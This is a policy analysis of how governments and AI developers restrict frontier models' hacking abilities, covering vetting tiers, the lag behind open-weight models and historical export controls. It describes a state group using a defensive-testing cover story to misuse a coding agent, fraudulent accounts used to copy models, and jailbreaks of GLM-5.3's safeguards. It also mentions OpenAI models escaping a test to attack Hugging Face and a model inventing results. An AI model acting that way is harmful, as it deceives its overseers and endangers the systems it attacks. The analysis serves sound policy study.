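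The government could publish criteria without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests adding a temporary category to the export-control list, where the department would describe the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then check its own models against that description. The category would still depend on the department's disputed power over access to hosted models, so a statute would be safer.

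Anthropic, working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, has proposed criteria for one part of the problem. The proposal is to score each way around a model's safeguards on four questions: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same work. A regulator could use similar questions and do the scoring itself, but it should not simply adopt a test that the companies wrote.

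Officials can fairly keep the tasks in the hacking test secret, because developers could tune a model to them. But the government could still publish the passing standard, the deadline and the appeal process, as examiners do.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that a licence for publishing model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The withdrawn *Bernstein* ruling on encryption code suggests that these protections would include firm deadlines and court review.

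Licensing would also have drawbacks. A slow review could keep a useful model from people who defend hospitals and banks against hackers, and an American licence would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights. Chatham House adds that restrictions just before release do not slow development. A licence that applied only to public release would not have covered the developers' own tests in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. The July version of the FRONTIER Act could have covered them, because its emergency orders extended to a company's internal use of a model.

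## How AI developers vet the users of their most capable models

After a government lets a company release a model, the company still has to decide which customers get it and with which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for customers who pass identity and background checks, and give everyone else more restricted models. These companies can monitor how a customer uses a model and cut off access immediately, which a DNA seller can't do after shipping an order. But requests from attackers and defenders often look the same, and the checks burden small and foreign defenders the most.

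### One model sold as two products

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. They differ almost entirely in their use of classifiers, AI systems that check what users ask Fable. At the June launch, if a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

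This arrangement costs the company little, because it trains one model and can change a customer's access without retraining it. But its safety depends on how hard the classifiers are to get past. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

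In April 2026 Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted for a general release, so it offered the first version, Mythos Preview, only through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. These organisations were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and announces about 150 new members in more than 15 countries.

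In August Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code without giving them direct access to the model. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Some risk remains, since a list of flaws in widely used open-source code would also help someone attack other users of that code.

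Anthropic opened applications to its Cyber Verification Program more widely on 6 October, with three levels of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It added Mythos 5.2 to the programme in November. The model costs $8 per million input tokens, down from $25 for Mythos Preview, so approval is now a bigger obstacle than price for many customers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
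|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

### A testing firm's application

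A small firm needs Red Team Access if clients pay it to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, sets out what the firm has to provide.

An administrator first gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and the selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

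The firm then has to show that it does this work. A recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a software flaw is enough. Without either, the firm must have been registered for at least a year, describe its services publicly, employ two testers with suitable certificates and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These checks are sensible, but a patient attacker could set up a front company and earn a credit by reporting a real flaw.

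The firm must also attest that it runs background checks on staff, controls their devices and uses phishing-resistant logins, though the attestation is only the firm's word. These safeguards matter because a spy who can't get approval may try to steal an approved customer's account.

Approval initially covers work on the firm's own systems. Since this firm works for clients, it needs a second approval. To get it, the firm explains who will operate the model and what clients will receive. Clients may get finished reports that staff have reviewed, but they can't prompt the model or see its raw answers.

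Anthropic decides which applicants get access. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal, such as the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which are the only customers spyware vendors say they sell to. A rejected firm can apply again after seven days.

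Once the firm is using the model, automated systems flag suspicious activity, which people can review. Anthropic normally requires customers to let it keep their data for this purpose. If the firm gives access to more than 75 people, all its workspaces lose their special access until the firm removes the extra users. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets Anthropic respond quickly to misuse, but a firm that has built its business around the model has little protection against a mistaken decision.

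### The government's influence on the customer list

In late April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to worries about security and a shortage of computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Five weeks later Anthropic carried out a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed, after what it described as weeks of collaboration with its partners and the government.

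The government's influence became much more direct with the June export order, when Anthropic's customers had to be on an official list of exempted partners. Since October, Anthropic has reviewed every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". It does not describe any government role in reviewing applications for the two lower tiers.

Involving officials makes sense when an applicant wants to test attacks on power grids or interbank transfers, since intelligence agencies may recognise a front company that Anthropic would miss. But Anthropic has not explained what happens when it and the government disagree, so a rejected applicant may never learn who objected.

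### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI was initially more open than Anthropic. In April, when Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, OpenAI was adding tiers to a programme for verified users, the highest of which gave access to a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). The programme is now called Daybreak and has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing.

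The two companies have since moved in opposite directions. An individual researcher who passes Anthropic's checks can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue, which leaves the standard safeguards in place on its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. An organisation needs Red to get fewer refusals from that model, and further approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

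According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, giving priority to governments, operators of essential services and major technology platforms. They get a specialised model that Google built to find and fix flaws.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main checks | Identity, proof of security work, security controls | Identity, intended use, internal review of suitability | Security history and record of ethical operations |
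| Individuals | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | No route described |
| Work for clients | Needs a second approval | Needs a separate partner programme | Access limited to internal security teams |
| Duties after approval | Keep within user limits; allow data retention by default | Report suspected misuse; don't share or resell access | Track employees' use; don't share or resell access |

The OpenAI column draws partly on OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and on its customer contract, which lets it suspend access without a refund. The Google column follows Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. None of these documents includes the number of applicants the company has rejected or expelled, so outsiders can't tell how strict the checks are in practice. Researchers could find out by submitting test applications, much as Esvelt's group tested DNA companies by submitting orders.

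For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must put someone in charge of watching for insider threats and report any misuse within 24 hours. These duties address the danger of a trusted insider, like the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case, who would pass a credential check. Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) promises access to "trusted researchers" but gives no criteria for choosing them.

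### Cover stories and false accounts

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators told the model it was doing defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. It broke into only a few targets and sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work.

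The operators needed no documents to back up their story. Under the new programmes, a customer who wants the least restricted models must support such a claim with evidence. This makes deception slower and more expensive, but a state can afford a convincing front company. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The spies also didn't need exceptional tools. Much of their software was open-source, and the attacks seen so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems.

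Developers can also use false accounts to copy a competitor's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and a busy programmer might have as many. The company therefore has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike. Requiring a passport for each account would make such a campaign much harder, but would also burden millions of ordinary users.

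### Identity checks by cloud providers

AI developers can't vet someone who rents computers and runs an open-weight model on them. Only the cloud provider can check that customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

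The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, which was behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rested on an order Trump had signed in his first term.

Even a finished rule would have had gaps. It would have covered only foreign customers, so a spy with a convincing American identity could have avoided it. Foreign cloud providers could also have kept renting out computers without checks. And knowing a customer's name reveals little about what the customer runs.

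Cloud companies currently play a smaller part in vetting. Customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft have to prove that they control the cloud account and link it to an application. Anthropic still decides whether to approve them.

### How this differs from selling DNA

An AI company that approves the wrong customer has many chances to discover the mistake, because it can see each request and compare it with the customer's earlier ones. It can also stop answering in the middle of an attack. A DNA company sees an order once and cannot follow the product after delivery.

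DNA companies start with official lists of dangerous pathogens, but AI companies have no agreed list of dangerous requests. Defenders and attackers may ask for the same attack code, a problem that also complicated the export rules on intrusion software. Defenders have the system owner's consent to the test, but the request rarely proves it. Anthropic asks some testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but it mostly has to trust them. As in DNA screening, most alerts will also be false.

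Dangerous requests may be easier to separate from acceptable ones in biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested models on biological requests they should refuse and others they should answer. After Google tightened its safeguards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the dangerous requests rose by almost 30 percent, and its answers to the acceptable ones were unaffected.

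### The cost to honest users

Anthropic estimated in June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The October programme is open to far more people, but its requirements favour established firms. Independent testers can't apply for Red Team Access however skilled they are, and even qualified firms wait more than two weeks because demand is high. Attackers who use open-weight models don't have to wait for approval. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits to lower the price for open-source security work, but the credits don't reduce the application paperwork.

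Foreign defenders' access is less secure, even after they pass vetting. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy for the June shutdown. A hospital in such a country could meet every requirement and still lose its tools because of a dispute in Washington. But supervised access can also widen use. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends offering biological tools over the internet with appropriate oversight, partly so that more researchers can use them.

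Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Mythos and Fable traffic for 30 days by default, logs staff access to it and promises not to train models on it. A security team's traffic may describe flaws the team has not yet fixed, so the stored data would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, Anthropic makes an exception only for eligible customers who already had an agreement that it would not keep their data, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

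## Why some controls lasted and how frontier AI differs

Vetting customers prevents misuse only while the people a company turns away can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, and estimates made that year of the gap in hacking ability ranged from four to seven months. The older controls that lasted mostly covered things that were hard to copy and that few foreign companies sold. AI chips fit that description fairly well, but published weights are much closer to encryption software.

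### The six cases side by side

| Case | Physical chokepoint | Suppliers | Cost of copying | Foreign availability | Can the state detect breaches? | Do sellers gain from the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Few | Very high | Low | Usually for material, rarely for designs | Partly, through public trust and capped liability |
| Imaging satellites | The satellites | One in 1999, many now | High | Low, then high | Yes | Only through government contracts |
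| Strong encryption | None | Many | Almost nothing | High | Rarely | No |
| Supercomputers | The machines, until clusters could replace them | Few, then many | High, then falling | Low, then high | Sometimes, by inspection | No |
| Synthetic DNA | Synthesis companies | Dozens | Moderate | High | Only through test orders | Only if competitors must screen too |
| Spyware | None | Dozens | Moderate | High | Mostly after outsiders report them | No |

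The properties that help controls last tend to occur together, so six cases can't show which one matters most. Nuclear power has nearly all of them and encryption has almost none. Cases with only some of them are more informative. Imaging satellites are expensive and impossible to hide, but the United States lost much of its power to withhold pictures once foreign companies sold equally good ones. Supercomputers were also physical, but buyers could use clusters of ordinary machines instead. A chokepoint therefore works only while buyers have no other supplier and no substitute.

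The government also has to want to refuse sales. Israel licensed a large share of the spyware market and could have blocked sales to many abusive buyers, but it gained diplomatically from those sales.

| Control | Still in force? | Covers most of the supply? | Changes who gets the capability? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor licences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survived |
| Accounting for nuclear material | Yes | Yes, at declared plants | Probably | Survived |
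| Secrecy of centrifuge designs | Yes | No, after Khan's theft | It delayed some buyers | Failed |
| Shutter control over satellites | Yes | Less each year | No known order | Failed |
| Informal requests to satellite companies | Yes, on a smaller scale | American pictures only | Newspapers more than enemies | Partly survived |
| Encryption export licences | Mostly dropped in 2000 | No | Ordinary users more than careful ones | Failed |
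| Computer speed limits of the 1990s | No | Not once clusters spread | For a few years | Failed after buying time |
| DNA screening | Yes | Perhaps, for whole genes | Doubtful, since 36 of 38 companies shipped the test orders | Unproven |
| Israel's spyware licence | Yes | A large part | When Israel's own interests were at stake | Partly survived |
| INPO's inspections | Yes | Every US nuclear operator | Not their purpose | Test does not fit |

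INPO is a poor comparison because it makes operators safer without deciding who may become one. Synthetic DNA was never a state monopoly, so its screening shows how sellers behave in an open market but little about what happens when a government gives up control of a technology. The reactor licence may also look stronger than it is. Hardly anyone wants to run a secret commercial power plant, so people have tried much less hard to evade the licence than to evade controls on weapons technology.

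### How long control lasts

Few controls keep a capability scarce forever, so the common measure is how long uncontrolled supply takes to catch up. Detailed satellite images reached the open market more than thirty years after spy satellites first took them. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. Goodman and colleagues assumed that governments lost control of a model of computer about two years after its launch. Strong ciphers were available abroad almost at once. Controls did not cause all of these delays, since a satellite would have been expensive even without a licence.

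For AI, the lag is measured in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability to the day the open-weight model's weights came out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

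Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind and scored about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5. An American company therefore made a model of similar general ability available worldwide less than six months after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 from foreigners.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on short hacking tasks. On long attacks against simulated networks, it matched only a model nearly seven months older. A long attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with that older model.

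In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, used the newer GLM-5.3 to reach its estimate. Epoch had put the general gap at only four months in May, so open models seemed to lag further behind in hacking than in other abilities. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag in hacking than in overall ability. The American testers rated GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model six months older, and similar in hacking to one only four months older.

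The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so Raschka's three months may understate the lag in real work. The true lag may also be longer because Raschka counts from the day a closed model went on public sale, and its developer may have had the same ability privately before then.

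### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, days before Moonshot published the weights (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

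The result is easy to overstate because the testers gave the model initial access to an undefended network designed to have a way through. The overall score for hacking ability also came from a single benchmark, so it has a wide margin of error.

The next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer to the frontier. Moonshot measured its ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so by this measure anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability 148 days later.

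### What defenders can do in that time

If defenders get a powerful model first, they can look for flaws before attackers have anything as good. Whether they benefit depends on how quickly they finish the job:

time to spare = lag − (time to find a flaw + time to write the fix + time to install it)

Suppose researchers take one month to find a software flaw, the maker takes one month to fix it, and a hospital takes three months to install the update. These figures are invented, but slow installation is common. If attackers get the same capability seven months after the researchers, the hospital is safe with two months to spare. If the lag is four months, the hospital is exposed for one month, and if it is three months, the hospital is exposed for two. Cutting the installation time from three months to one would help this hospital as much as a control that delayed attackers by another two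 months.

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April is the clearest attempt to use the lag this way. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe the 10,000 flaws found by Anthropic's partners as a head start, which ended about five months later when GLM-5.3 arrived. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that restricted release is worthwhile. The figure also counts flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

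Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without any further click. It did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each and within 48 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preparation, and a similar sum on a failed attempt to attack Chrome.

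Some of the Firefox attacks also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but a model that needs two days can still finish an attack before the next update.

Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, staff at the AI company Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off an attack in July by OpenAI models that had broken out of a test. In October, security teams had to deal with many newly disclosed flaws. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the teams were under strain, but thinks this "seems like the system working".

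### Controls that drive buyers away

A control can also shorten the lag by giving foreign buyers a reason to build or support an alternative. The United States ran GPS, its satellite navigation system, for the military but offered civilians a free signal, which it deliberately blurred to an accuracy of about 100 metres. Users corrected much of the error with readings from a nearby fixed station, and the US Coast Guard itself broadcast such corrections to ships. President Clinton ended the blurring in May 2000.

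The European Union still approved its own system, Galileo, two years later. European governments did not want their transport and industry to depend on a signal that the American military could still degrade or switch off. They also wanted the jobs and prestige, so the blurring was only one cause. China had begun work on BeiDou in 1994 and, as a military rival, would probably have built it whatever the United States did with the civilian signal. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and China completed BeiDou in 2020. Dropping a control may therefore not win back customers who have already seen how it could be used.

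The effect of satellite export rules is harder to measure. A Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed in 1996, and American companies, without the required licence, helped Chinese engineers investigate. Congress responded by moving all communications satellites to the munitions list from March 1999, which slowed licensing even for sales to allies. The French company Alcatel then began selling satellites without American-controlled parts, so Chinese rockets could launch them. By industry estimates, the American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from roughly 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent by the mid-2000s.

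American satellite manufacturers blamed the export rules for their loss of market share. Others pointed out that the telecoms crash had cut demand and that European competitors had improved. Market shares also vary a lot from year to year in such a small industry. If customers order 20 large satellites a year, each order is worth five percentage points. American companies probably lost some sales because of the rules, but nobody has separated those losses from the ones with other causes. Congress allowed the President to loosen the rules in 2013, and officials moved most communications satellites off the munitions list the next year.

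Foreign governments learned a similar lesson about dependence from the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski advise small and middle-sized states to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. They don't recommend trying to match the leading developers, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. They also warn that relying on open-weight models is politically risky, since Chinese companies now lead in publishing them.

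Those companies are selling the alternative. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Europe needed well over a decade to get Galileo working, but a business with suitable chips can download a replacement for a blocked model within days. If hosted models are restricted, American companies could therefore lose foreign customers much faster than the United States lost foreign GPS users by blurring the signal.

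### Chips, weights, hosted access and downloads

| Property | AI chips | Closed weights | Hosted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chokepoint | Factories and their tools | None, though few sites hold the file | The provider's computers | Only the chips needed to run large models |
| Suppliers | One to three for many steps | A few developers | Developers and cloud companies | Anyone with a copy |
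| Cost of copying | Enormous | Almost nothing | Moderate, by training on a model's answers | Almost nothing |
| Foreign availability | Limited at the leading edge | Months behind | Months behind | Worldwide |
| Can anyone detect breaches? | Partly, by counting chips | Mainly while a theft is in progress | Often, because the provider sees each request | No |
| Do sellers gain from the control? | No, they lose sales | Yes | Partly | No |

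Chips come closest to the nuclear case. Restricting them doesn't take away existing models, but it can make the next one slower to build. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes the head of a security company who thinks China lacks the advanced chips it needs to compete at the frontier. Five months later, a Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier. That might mean the chip controls don't work, or that the gap would have closed without them. According to The Decoder, the American government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of having export-controlled chips and of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. If both accusations are true, the small gap partly reflects poor enforcement.

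Controls on closed weights align with the owner's commercial interests, unlike the export rules on encryption software in the 1990s. Software companies wanted to sell strong encryption everywhere, whereas an AI developer that spent a fortune on training a model already wants to keep its weights secret. The government can therefore rely on the developer to want to protect the weights, though not necessarily to be able to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

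Sellers of hosted access have more mixed interests. A provider wants to stop competitors from copying its model through false accounts, but it loses money each time it turns away an honest customer. Hosted access is still the easiest thing to control quickly, but as with the satellite pictures, the controls are weaker when customers can get something similar from foreign providers.

A developer can restrict access to a model before publishing its weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to find some software flaws but rarely enough to get the fixes installed. After publication, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as AISI points out. Refusals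 built into the model offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts.

One weak chokepoint remains after a model's weights are published, because most users would have to rent the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, as is common. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 18 chips. The hosting companies that rent them out could check their customers and watch for attacks. At present such checks seem weak, since none of the companies that Ament and colleagues used to run GLM-5.3 refused to help attack Firefox.

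Hosting companies will not remain a chokepoint for any particular level of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip catch up with the frontier within a year. After that, users can run a model with that level of ability without a hosting company.

### Returning frontier AI to a monopoly

Some people conclude that companies should not supply the most dangerous models at all. A single public owner would have no competitors to lose customers to, so it could delay a model until its safeguards worked. It would not have to persuade sellers to act against their interests, which was the main difficulty in controlling spyware and DNA. An international monopoly would also deal with foreign availability. About 90 percent of the computing power is in the United States and China, so an agreement between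 them could in principle cover most of the supply.

The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's most dangerous nuclear facilities. No country could have vetoed punishments for cheating. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The plan was never adopted, even though only one country had the bomb at the time and no company sold it. Any such plan for frontier AI would have to deal with two leading countries, several competing companies and millions of customers from the start.

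A national monopoly would be easier to create, but foreign companies could keep publishing weights. Governments also lose secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and within a month the WannaCry attack, which used one of them, disrupted British hospitals. A government that owned the only frontier models would also have little reason to restrain its own use of them. The Polish services that bought Pegasus spyware were already subject to legal limits and judicial oversight, but they still used it on an opposition campaign manager.

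A monopoly also couldn't recover weights that developers have already published. A monopoly makes more sense for future models that are far more dangerous and need far more computing power, because those would still depend on large, visible data centres. Even then, each side would want proof that the other was not training models in secret, and Ansari estimates that the equipment to monitor this is years away.

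### Relying on resilience

Others draw the opposite conclusion and would put most of the effort into making society more resilient. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026) accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

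Resilience has an advantage over control because it works wherever the attacker's model came from. A hospital that installs updates promptly and keeps good backups is better protected against attacks using an American model, a stolen one or a downloaded Chinese one, and it stays protected after the lag ends. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that AI does not yet give attackers a way into systems with sound basic security. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies as an admission that nobody can now limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

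But slow organisational change also hurts defenders. A small criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a budget, a supplier and a maintenance window before it can replace an old system. Good security habits may not be enough either, because the attack in the Firefox experiments worked on fully updated browsers.

Defenses against a new virus take longer to deploy than software updates. The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months to get from a published virus sequence to emergency approval, which was exceptionally fast. A country relying on resilience alone would need vaccine factories, stockpiles and good ventilation in place before a dangerous model became downloadable. If that happened three to seven months after a closed model first showed the ability, the country would not have time to build them in between.
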